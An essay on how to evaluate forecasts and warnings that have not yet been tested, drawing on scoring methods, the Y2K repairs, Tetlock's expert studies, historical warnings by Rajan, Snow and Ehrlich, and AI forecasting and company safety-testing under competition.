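The gap between two conditional forecasts can be a badly wrong estimate of the condition's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mandates may reduce deaths, but governments are also more likely to impose them when many people are dying.

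Invented figures show how misleading the gap can be. Suppose severe and mild waves are equally likely, and the government imposes a mandate in 90% of severe waves and 10% of mild ones.

| | Deaths with a mandate | Deaths without a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe wave | 250,000 | 300,000 |
| Mild wave | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The mandate saves lives in both kinds of wave. But a good forecaster should expect 233,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 120,000 if there isn't, because a mandate usually means the wave is severe. Similarly, if AI developers would agree to slow down only after something alarming, an honest forecaster might give a higher chance of disaster if they agree than if they don't, even while believing that slowing down helps.

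Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the government imposed the policy at once, with everything else unchanged. This is the question people care about, but no outcome can settle it, because we never see the same country with and without the policy. They therefore divide forecasters with strong track records into two separate groups and score each person on how well they predict the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question seriously, the best strategy is to do the same.

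In an experiment on questions that did have answers, forecasters scored with this method were as accurate as those scored on outcomes with a proper scoring rule. Both groups were more accurate than a control group scored neither way. In a second study, forecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths.

Still, the method rewards agreement, and people can agree on a mistake. Three forecasters who all answer "zero" without effort would win the same prize as three who all work carefully. Karger and colleagues argue that this is much less likely if everyone knows that at least one participant always tries seriously. Forecasters also have reason to ignore private information if they doubt that the other group has it. That would be a particular weakness for questions about AI companies, where a few insiders may know how much testing takes place.

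### If the time has not come

A 30-year forecast made in 2023 runs until 2053. If people judge it earlier and the harm hasn't happened, the date of any harm is *right-censored*, meaning they know only that it falls after the date of observation. Similarly, if a light bulb still works after three years, we know it will last longer than that, but not how much longer.

Sometimes it is sensible to wait before scoring a forecast. Hausfather and colleagues left a set of 2007 projections out of their main analysis because ten years of temperatures were too few to support many conclusions. But evaluators can also score the part of a forecast that covers the period that has already passed. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) explain how in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which has to judge forecasts of when a river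 will flood even if it doesn't flood during the forecast period.

One of their scores is

∫₀^τ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds.

Here τ is the date of observation and t is the date of the event. F(s) is the forecast probability that the event will have happened by time s, and 1{s ≥ t} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The expression in brackets is the difference between the forecast and the outcome at each moment, and its square is the Brier score for that moment. The integral adds these scores from the start up to τ. Forecasts for dates after τ don't affect the result, and the method still works if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen.

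Suppose a worried forecaster expects an AI disaster at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, so that F(s) = 1 − e^(−0.1s). This implies a 9.5% chance within one year and 26% within three. A calm forecaster expects a rate of 0.01 a year, which implies 1% and 3%. If λ is the rate, three quiet years give a score of

∫₀³ (1 − e^(−λs))² ds = 3 − 2(1 − e^(−3λ))/λ + (1 − e^(−6λ))/(2λ).

If a disaster comes after one year, the forecaster's penalty at each moment s in that year is F(s)², for having given any probability to a disaster by then. Over the remaining two years, the penalty at each moment is (1 − F(s))², for not having been certain that the disaster would have happened by then.

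| What happens in the three years | Worried forecaster's score | Calm forecaster's score |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0.072 | 0.001 |
| A disaster after one year | 1.35 | 1.92 |

After three quiet years, the calm forecaster scores better by only 0.07. An early disaster would put the worried forecaster ahead by 0.57, about eight times as much. Even if the worried forecaster's rate is exactly right, there is a 74% chance that the three years will be quiet and the calm forecaster will score better.

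Proper scoring rules reward honesty on average over many cases, but they can disagree about who did better in a single case. If the disaster came in the last month of the third year, the calm forecaster would still have the better score, having been closer to the truth for nearly all of the time. Taggart and colleagues also describe a logarithmic score, which depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It would instead favour the worried forecaster, who gave a disaster on that date a much higher probability.

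After three quiet years, the logarithmic scores are 0.30 for the worried forecaster and 0.03 for the calm one. The gap of 0.27 is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to a quiet period. That ratio is also the likelihood ratio for updating a belief about the hazard, so scoring and updating use the same information.

Someone who gave a 2% chance of disaster over the first three years and a 60% chance over the fourth would score at most 0.0012 after three years without a disaster. That score is nearly perfect, but it is no evidence for the 60% forecast.

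Whether a warning can be scored early also depends on how it is phrased. Taggart and colleagues proved that no proper method of early scoring exists for forecasts of an average waiting time. For example, two people might both give a light bulb a 90% chance of failing after exactly one year. For the remaining 10%, one expects it to fail after 4 years and the other after 14. Their average waiting times are 1.3 and 2.3 years, but their forecasts are identical for the first three years, so nothing that happens in that time can favour one average over the other.

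Forecasts that give the chance of an event by a set date do not have this problem. We can score "a 10% chance by the end of 2027" as soon as 2027 ends, and partly score it before then, but we can't score "on average, in about ten years" that early.

The Bureau's flood forecasts show that cases without a flood can be very useful when there are many of them. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that forecast river heights at eight places up to seven days ahead. In more than 81% of the 665 sets of forecasts, the river did not reach even the minor flood level in that time. The scores still showed a statistically significant difference between the systems, with averages of 3.3 and 3.7 hours for minor floods. This was possible because there were hundreds of forecasts and some did end in floods. For AI, there is only one three-year period, and no catastrophe to compare it with.

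### If people acted on the warning

A *performative prediction* is a forecast that changes the outcome it is about. It is a self-defeating warning if it prevents the outcome it predicts. For example, a radio station that predicts heavy traffic on a road may persuade drivers to avoid the road, leaving it clear.

Suppose some harm has an 80% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 25% chance if people do, and that people act whenever they hear a forecast above 50%. Then no forecast can match the true chance, even if the forecaster anticipates how people will react, because any forecast above 50% makes the true chance 25% and any forecast of 50% or less makes it 80%.

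The trap arises in this example because acting lowers the chance below the level at which people act. If action lowered it only to 60%, there would be no trap, because a forecaster could say 60%, people would act, and the forecast would be correct.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that conditional forecasts can solve the problem. A forecaster might give an 80% chance of harm if nobody acts and a 25% chance if people do. Both estimates can be correct whatever people decide after hearing them. This works only if the forecast affects the harm solely through the action it names. For example, a warning about AI might lead companies to test more but also attract investors by advertising the technology's power. A forecast that named only the testing could then still change its own outcome.

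Even then, an ordinary score can reward a dishonest forecaster. Suppose people hear a forecast for each course and choose the one with the lower risk. An honest forecaster puts the risk of harm at 80% if people do nothing and 25% if they act. People act, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead claims that acting would raise the risk to 90%, people do nothing, so the false 90% is never tested. Only the 80% forecast is scored, and its expected score is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The forecaster therefore gets a better score by lying, even though the lie more than triples the chance of harm.

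Boeken and colleagues proved that standard scoring rules cannot rule out this sort of manipulation in general. They propose rewarding the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out for the people who rely on the forecast, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. They also propose estimating how unpredictable the outcome of each course of action is, and not penalising the forecaster for error due to that unpredictability. The second method requires at least two observed outcomes for every course of action people take, so it cannot be used for a single global catastrophe.

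Someone judging an old warning can check the 25% more easily than the 80%. The 80% concerns what would have happened if everyone had ignored the warning, and a claim that people averted the harm depends on that figure.

### The Year 2000 repairs

In the 1990s, organisations around the world set out to repair computer programs that stored years as two digits and might mistake 2000 for 1900. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) puts the spending at hundreds of billions of dollars. There was little disruption when 2000 arrived, and people have disagreed since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

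The quiet outcome of the Y2K computer problem would have looked much the same whether repairs averted a crisis or the danger was small. Bruce McConnell, who directed the International Y2K Cooperation Center, said the problem "would have significantly disrupted everyday life in many parts of the world" if people had left it alone, and he credited millions of officials and technicians with averting the crisis (quoted in USINFO 2000). But his organisation existed to reduce the problem.

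The economist John Quiggin, who had made fun of the Y2K scare in 1999, later argued that countries which did almost nothing were unaffected, and called this "clear evidence that the risks were overstated" (*Mini Y2K on the way*, 2005). His comparison has some force because it tests a forecast made beforehand. In September 1999, a US Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy (Los Angeles Times, *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*). Afterwards the committee admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising" (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath*).

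Yet the comparison is weaker than Quiggin suggests. It requires knowing which countries were unprepared, and the committee struggled to get accurate information about that or about how much other countries depended on computers. Reports of readiness came mostly from the organisations themselves. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, an earlier report by the committee, likened this to letting students grade their own tests. Some failures may also have gone unreported. Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said there had been more problems overseas than the press had covered because many people were embarrassed to talk about them (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Bennett had led the American effort to raise the alarm, so he had reason to emphasise those failures.

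A problem like the one with mask mandates also arises here, because the organisations with the most to lose had the most reason to make repairs. For example, 100 banks might each have a 40% chance of a serious failure without repairs and a 2% chance with them, while 100 farms each have a 2% chance without repairs. If only the banks make repairs, about two banks and two farms will fail. Repairs can then look unnecessary because the farms did just as well without them, although they prevented about 38 failures at the banks.

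A better comparison would match organisations that had made repairs with ones that had not, but that used the same software and depended on it equally. Someone independent would count failures the same way in both groups. An even more direct test would have been to keep a copy of each unrepaired system, disconnect it from anything important, and set its clock forward to 1 January 2000. Supporters of the repairs said tests had found many faults, but Quiggin dismissed these reports as anecdotes and said there had been essentially no proper research. A published record of such tests, including how serious each fault was, could have settled much of the argument.

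Quiggin writes in *Y2K*, a retrospective from 25 years after the event, that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the size of the problem or on whether another response would have been better. He mentions a 30-page American report that concluded the repair programme had succeeded, but that small businesses would have been right to wait and fix whatever broke.

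The evidence counts against the forecasts of widespread breakdown in poorly prepared countries. It doesn't show what would have happened to American banks or power companies without repairs, so "averted" is a possible but unproven verdict for them. The dispute might be much narrower if people had arranged a comparison in 1998.

AI developers could still test a warning after acting on it. If a warning leads a company to add a safeguard or another month of testing, the company could run the model without the safeguard in a sealed environment, or record which faults the extra month uncovered and what effects they might have had after release. The results would be much better evidence about the warning than the fact that nothing happened, though they would not establish that the company had averted a catastrophe.

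### Counting only the disasters

People tend to examine forecasts after a catastrophe, when they ask who predicted it, rather than at random. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that this habit can discredit even the best forecasters. If people judge forecasts only after disasters, forecasters do best by predicting disaster every time.

Suppose 100 occasions each carry a 10% risk of disaster, and ten disasters occur. An honest forecaster says 10% every time, an alarmist says 100%, and a denier says 0%. Their average Brier scores depend heavily on which occasions people look at.

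| Occasions counted | Honest forecaster (10%) | Alarmist (100%) | Denier (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 disasters | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| The 90 quiet occasions | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| All 100 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

An alarmist looks perfect if forecasts are scored only after disasters, as does a denier if they are scored only in quiet periods. The honest forecaster ranks first only when all periods are scored. People who declare the fear of an AI race refuted after a quiet spell, or vindicated after an accident, are reading only one row of this table.

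Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knew as much as anyone could about each outcome. Another, whom they called the extremist, had the same knowledge but added 2.5 to every forecast. The informed forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the informed forecaster missed by 1.35 and the extremist by only 1.16. Extreme outcomes usually result partly from bad luck that nobody could have foreseen, so good forecasts of them tend to be too low.

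Forecasts of *when* something will happen are open to the same mistake. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products and several forecasters who predicted when each would break. After four months, about 21% of the products had broken. When only those products were scored, a pessimist who consistently expected products to break too soon beat a forecaster who used the same information correctly, by 0.24 to 0.32. When the researchers included the products that were still working and used a proper score with a six-month cut-off, the better forecaster won by 0.23 to 0.28.

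Outside simulations, the consequences can be serious. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors tried a group of scientists for failing to warn the public. A court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison, though the scientists were later acquitted. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior foresight. Lerch and colleagues argue that we can't tell from one correct prediction whether these economists had foresight or were lucky, unless we also know how often they predicted crises that never came.

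One recommended method is to group forecasts by the probability given, rather than by what happened. If someone often gives a 10% chance of disaster, we can check whether disaster followed about 10% of the time. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time, so they needed to lower those estimates.

Comparing forecasters by their scores takes many cases. If the true risk is 10%, a person who says 1% will usually get a better Brier score in any single case than a person who says 10%, but over 100 independent cases the person who says 10% will have the better average score about 94% of the time. Nobody will observe 100 independent AI catastrophes, but forecasts of a leading indicator, such as how long each company will spend testing its next model, could provide dozens of scored cases within a few years.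 Those cases would provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, because a few companies release most of the leading models and watch each other closely.

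## When is "not yet tested" only an excuse?

A forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can nearly always reply that it has not been tested yet. Sometimes this is true, because the condition it depended on was not met or the period it covers has years left. But people who were mistaken say it too, so the reply needs checking.

### How experts explain their failures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts and their explanations of the results. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 284 specialists made about 29,000 predictions on matters such as wars between states and the growth of emerging markets. An expert might have had to divide ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or gaining strength. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*,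 a review of Tetlock's 2005 book about the study, Collins reports that the experts did barely better than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance. Simple rules that projected the recent past forward did better than the experts.

Tetlock sorted the experts by their style of thinking. *Hedgehogs* apply one big idea to everything, while *foxes* combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes forecast better and changed their minds more after a surprise. Tetlock used the experts' own earlier odds to calculate how much each surprise should have changed their beliefs. Foxes made about 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs changed their beliefs in the wrong direction.

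Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory. She gives an event a 90% chance if the theory is right and 30% if it is wrong, and the event doesn't happen. That result had a 10% chance if the theory was right and a 70% chance if it was wrong, so her odds should fall from 4:1 to 4:7, and her confidence from 80% to 36%. If she moved 59% of the way to 36%, she would stop at 54%, and if she moved 19% of the way, she would still be 72% sure.

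Experts who resist changing their minds tend to use one of four defences:

- The condition was not met, so the forecast never applied.
- The event almost happened.
- The event will happen later.
- It was the right mistake to make, because it was better to be safe than sorry.

Collins says that Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to allow for near misses and for mistakes on the safe side, but the hedgehogs still did worse. Some experts who had thought themselves good at forecasting when the study began sounded by the end as if they doubted that anyone could do it. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (Epstein, 2019) quotes Tetlock's conclusion that there was often "a curiously inverse relationship" between how well forecasters thought they were doing and how well they did.

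### When each defence is true

An unmet condition is a good defence if the forecaster named it beforehand, other people can check that it failed, and it affects the mechanism behind the forecast. Suppose a householder says that the pipe in the shed will burst if there is a frost on Friday while the family is away. The frost comes, but the family stays at home and the pipe survives. One condition failed, but having people in the house doesn't warm a pipe in the shed, so the forecast was still wrong.

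The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs more generally. According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), he argued that nobody can do well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock studied, but that hedgehogs are good at conditional ones, such as how much the economy will grow if the government spends heavily. That may be true, and it would be unfair to call a theory useless because its author couldn't predict the spending. But then hedgehogs should make conditional forecasts that can fail. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock said test questions should pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer them without asking what the words meant. They admitted that such tests are hard to design.

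The near-miss defence needs evidence of how close the event came, preferably from someone with no stake in the forecast. Suppose one forecaster gave a disaster a 90% chance and another gave it 10%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.01 (lower is better). An inquiry then finds that the disaster had a 30% chance of happening and that luck prevented it. Given that 30% chance, their expected scores were 0.57 and 0.25. Using expected scores narrows the gap from 0.80 to 0.32, but the forecaster who said 10% still does better.

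People also tend to apply this defence only to themselves. Tetlock's experts often asked for credit because their prediction had nearly come true, but almost none of them said a rival deserved the same credit. Imagining an outcome in detail can also make it seem closer to having happened. When Tetlock divided the question of Canada's possible breakup into many detailed scenarios, the experts' probabilities added up to 1.58 on average instead of 1, and the foxes' added up to 2.09. Anyone who lists all the ways a disaster could have happened may likewise come to feel that it nearly did.

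A forecast may still come true if its deadline hasn't passed. Once the deadline passes, the forecaster may be right to set a new one, but the original forecast still counts as a miss. Suppose someone gives a crisis an 80% chance of happening within three years, and repeats the forecast twice after it fails. If 80% had been correct each time, the chance of three misses would be 0.2^3, or 0.8%. Collins adds that the hedgehogs who appealed to the long run held very different political views, so only a few of them could be right about where the world was heading.

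The "right mistake" defence can justify advice without justifying a forecast. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 5%. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% should recommend it, although it will be unnecessary nine times in ten. But if that person announced a 60% chance to get attention, the announcement was false even though the precaution was sensible.

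### Three old warnings

In August 2005, central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to discuss the legacy of Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as head of the US Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told them that changes in finance had brought new dangers along with large benefits (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*). He was worried about incentives. Investment managers earn more when they beat the competition, and one way to do so is to take a risk that pays a little extra in most years and loses heavily in a rare bad one. Until the bad year comes, the extra returns look like skill. Managers also feel safer doing what their rivals do, so many institutions can end up with the same hidden risk. If losses then appeared and nobody knew which banks had them, banks might stop lending to each other.

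The audience was unimpressed. Kohn (2005), in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, answered for the Federal Reserve by setting out what he called the Greenspan doctrine, a belief that private interest and technological change bring benefits in a stable economy. Former Treasury secretary Larry Summers reportedly called the warning misguided or Luddite (The Week, *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world*, 2026). In 2007 banks grew afraid to lend to each other, and in September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

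Rajan's warning proved right. The crisis came largely in the way he had described, although economists still argue about how much bankers' pay contributed. At the start of 2007, someone defending Rajan could have said only that the crisis would come later, and would have been right, so a defence that sounds like an excuse may be correct.

But the warning had a serious weakness, because a crisis could support it while no period of calm, however long, could refute it. The paper behind the speech, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, says that economies may be more exposed to financial turmoil "under some conditions", and Rajan attached no date or probability to the warning. The account of incentives was easier to test. Before 2007, an investigator could have checked whether managers with the strongest rewards for beating their rivals were taking more of these rare, hidden risks.

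The novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a physicist, gave a much bolder warning. In December 1960 he told a meeting of American scientists that the world had to choose between accepting some risk by restricting nuclear weapons and facing certain disaster. He said that if countries reached no agreement on tests, if the arms race sped up and if more countries joined it, then some of the bombs would go off within ten years. His warning had conditions, a deadline and a probability close to 100%.

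No nuclear weapon went off in war or by accident in the next ten years. Snow had expected disaster because he thought that if enough countries made enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. Exposure to that risk increased during the decade, as China tested its first bomb in 1964 and the world's stock of warheads nearly doubled. A defender of Snow could point out that one of his conditions partly failed in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. But the treaty did not stop anyone making bombs, and making them mattered more to his argument than testing them.

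The near-miss defence is stronger. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The Cuban missile crisis followed in 1962. These events are good evidence that the danger was real, but they don't justify certainty.

Ten years without the nuclear explosions Snow predicted were strong evidence against his certainty, but only weak evidence against a more modest fear. If we read his certainty as a 95% chance within ten years, it implies a hazard of about 26% a year. A quiet decade then had a 5% chance, compared with 90% if the ten-year risk was only 10%. Someone evenly divided between those two views beforehand should afterwards have been only about 5% confident in Snow's. But if the hazard was 3% a year, which is still alarming for nuclear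 explosions, a quiet decade had a 74% chance.

The verdict "averted" doesn't fit Snow's prediction, because Snow said the only alternative to certain disaster was to restrict the weapons themselves. In 1962 the American government ordered coded locks for its nuclear weapons in Europe, and such safeguards may have prevented an explosion, but Snow had not said that locks would be enough.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich made one forecast that failed outright and another whose failure is harder to interpret. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Population grew as expected, but famines killed far fewer people than that, so the forecast was refuted. New high-yield crops helped feed the extra people, but plant breeders had developed them before the book came out, so they weren't a response to its warning.

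In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the total inflation-adjusted price had risen by September 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by about 800 million in those ten years, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

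The bet had a fixed end date and no conditions, so the forecast that these metals would become more expensive by 1990 was refuted. People later argued about whether Simon had been lucky with the decade. Prices were high in 1980 after the commodity boom of the 1970s, and a recession soon reduced demand for metals. Economists who tried the same bet on every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 found that Ehrlich would have won about three in five. This is weak evidence for Ehrlich, because most of those periods overlap and fewer than eleven separate decades fit into the same span.

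If metal prices depend mostly on booms and recessions, the bet was a poor test of Ehrlich's theory that population growth makes resources scarce. Suppose Simon had a 40% chance of winning if the theory was right and a 60% chance if it was wrong. His win should then have reduced an undecided observer's confidence in the theory from 50% to 40%. The bet barely tested the theory, but that objection would have been more convincing in 1980, when Ehrlich instead treated metal prices as a fair measure by accepting the bet.

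People who test two theories against each other can also miss the possibility that each is half right. Some experts in Tetlock's early work thought Mikhail Gorbachev was a real reformer who would hold the Soviet Union together for a while. Others thought the Soviet Union could not reform and was losing legitimacy. As Epstein explains, Gorbachev did reform the country, and his reforms unleashed forces in the republics outside Russia, where the state had lost its legitimacy. *"Foxes" are better at predicting the future than "hedgehogs"* (2019) quotes a passage in which Epstein says that the few experts who had accepted both ideas saw that the Soviet Union was near its end.

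### Can a good record stand in for a test?

If a long-range warning can't be tested yet, we might trust whoever has been right about smaller things. Skill at short-range forecasting exists and lasts. Between 2011 and 2013 the American intelligence community ran a tournament with more than 200 questions. Tetlock and colleagues, whose team won, put the best 2% of their forecasters into elite groups each year and called them *superforecasters*. Their scores did not slip back towards the average the following year, as they should have if these people had merely been lucky.

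It is less clear that this skill extends to distant catastrophes. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a field with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". To try to find out, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022 to forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts.

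By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared each person's accuracy on those questions with their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about the coming century than the others.

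This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant to long-run judgment. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score and could hide a weak link. The questions also favoured people who expect little to happen. Two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

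The two groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
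| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But one general improvement in AI could produce all four, so they aren't independent and the true ratio is much smaller. These results can only show who understood the pace of AI better, because none of the four questions was about what developers do when a rival catches up.

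More recent forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. It reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. According to him, it seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

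Three of Todd's formal forecasts fell within his predicted range, and two were much too slow. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. A forecaster can therefore misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how soon it will affect society.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of that pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

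The warning about racing usually assumes, among other things, that models can do serious harm. If such models arrive earlier than expected, the warning can be tested earlier, and "it will happen later" stops being a good defence sooner. But correctly predicting the speed of AI progress is no evidence that someone is right about how companies respond to competition. A forecaster's record on short-range questions can substitute for a test of the long-range warning only if both involve the same mechanism. Forecasts of how much companies will test their models after a rival catches up would meet that requirement.

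Even on a single subject, forecasts become less accurate as they extend further into the future. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that accuracy fell faster on topics where experts had no advantage in short-range forecasting. So a poor short-range record is a reason to distrust a long-range forecast on the same topic, while a good one is only mildly reassuring.

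### Five questions

These cases suggest a procedure for judging a warning about an AI race, or a claim that such a warning has failed.

1. *What did the forecaster say before the outcome?* Use the original words, since memory shifts once people know what happened. Look for a condition, a harm, a date and a probability. A warning with none of these is too vague to judge.
2. *Did the condition hold?* If it failed, the warning is untested, provided that the missing part matters to the mechanism. The test ban of 1963 did little to rescue Snow's forecast because the number of bombs kept rising.
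3. *Was there enough exposure?* Work out how likely the forecaster's own figures made a quiet period. Snow's made a quiet decade almost impossible, but a hazard of 10% a year makes three quiet years likely.
4. *Did the leading indicators move?* If the condition held and developers behaved as before, the forecaster can't call the whole warning untested, because part of it has failed. If behaviour changed as predicted, that part has support even though no disaster has occurred.
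5. *Did anyone act on the warning?* If so, consider whether their action averted the harm. If nobody acted and the answers to the second and third questions are yes, the absence of harm counts against the warning.

Anyone who calls a fear "untested" must also say what would count as failure, and by when. Otherwise, they can use the word to excuse a failed prediction indefinitely. A forecaster might say, "If two leading developers are within three months of each other at the end of 2027, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them will cut its testing time by a quarter during 2028." If the developers are that close and neither makes the cut, the forecaster has to accept a miss at the start of 2029. If critics had put the chance at 20%, the miss had a 30% chance on the forecaster's view and an 80% chance on the critics', so an observer who started with 50% confidence in the forecaster's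 view should lower it to 27%.

Tetlock and colleagues propose "reputational bets", in which the two sides agree, before they see the data, how far each will change its confidence after each possible result. Simon and Ehrlich had agreed only on who would pay, so Ehrlich could lose the money without conceding anything about population. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues also propose keeping scorecards to encourage people to honour such bets.

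The rule applies both to critics who say the fear was wrong and to supporters who say it was right. Critics should be able to name something short of a catastrophe that would have changed their minds, such as a company shortening its tests to match a rival's launch. Supporters who point to an accident should say what they would have concluded if the same companies, under the same pressure, had gone another year without one.

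## What has happened to safety at AI companies under competition?

If competition makes AI developers less careful, we would expect them to spend less time on testing well before any disaster occurs. There is little public evidence about testing time. In April 2025 The Decoder, a technology news site, mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. These reports fit Toner's testimony about launch dates.

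OpenAI gave a different account of its testing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of its rules for models that could cause severe harm. It said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It also said it had built automated tests to keep up, and that experts would still examine some questions in depth. A shorter review could be just as thorough if software does in an hour what used to take a tester a week.

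Records of faults could show whether a company shortened its safety reviews because its tools improved or because it wanted to match a rival's launch. Suppose it cuts reviews from 60 days to 20. If better tools justify the cut, testers should find as many faults before each release as they did before, and users should find no more afterwards. If the company is only trying to keep up with a rival, more faults should reach users. Competition could still matter even if the tools are better, because a company with no rivals could have used the saved time for extra tests.

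A change in a testing schedule is also hard to interpret without the reason for it. In October 2024 Anthropic raised the amount of improvement it allowed in a model between full assessments from three months' worth to six. It explained in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

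A change in May 2025 looks more suspicious. Anthropic narrowed the security part of a stricter set of safeguards in the same month it first applied them, so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said this was because few employees could steal a model, and the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. But a demanding rule becomes inconvenient when it takes effect even if no rival is close, so the timing alone doesn't show that competition caused the change.

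### Rules that depend on rivals

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism.

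The promise about overall risk would offer less protection if several developers made it. Suppose the first badly protected system creates a 10% chance of disaster each year, and each further one adds 1 percentage point. Four more developers could each argue that one point is not a meaningful increase, but together they would raise the chance to 14%.

The clause shows that OpenAI was prepared to let a rival's conduct affect its standards, but not that it has lowered them. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to see when it makes one.

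Anthropic changed its own rules more drastically in 2026. Its earlier policy set out levels of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had also committed to pausing development. The new version, which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

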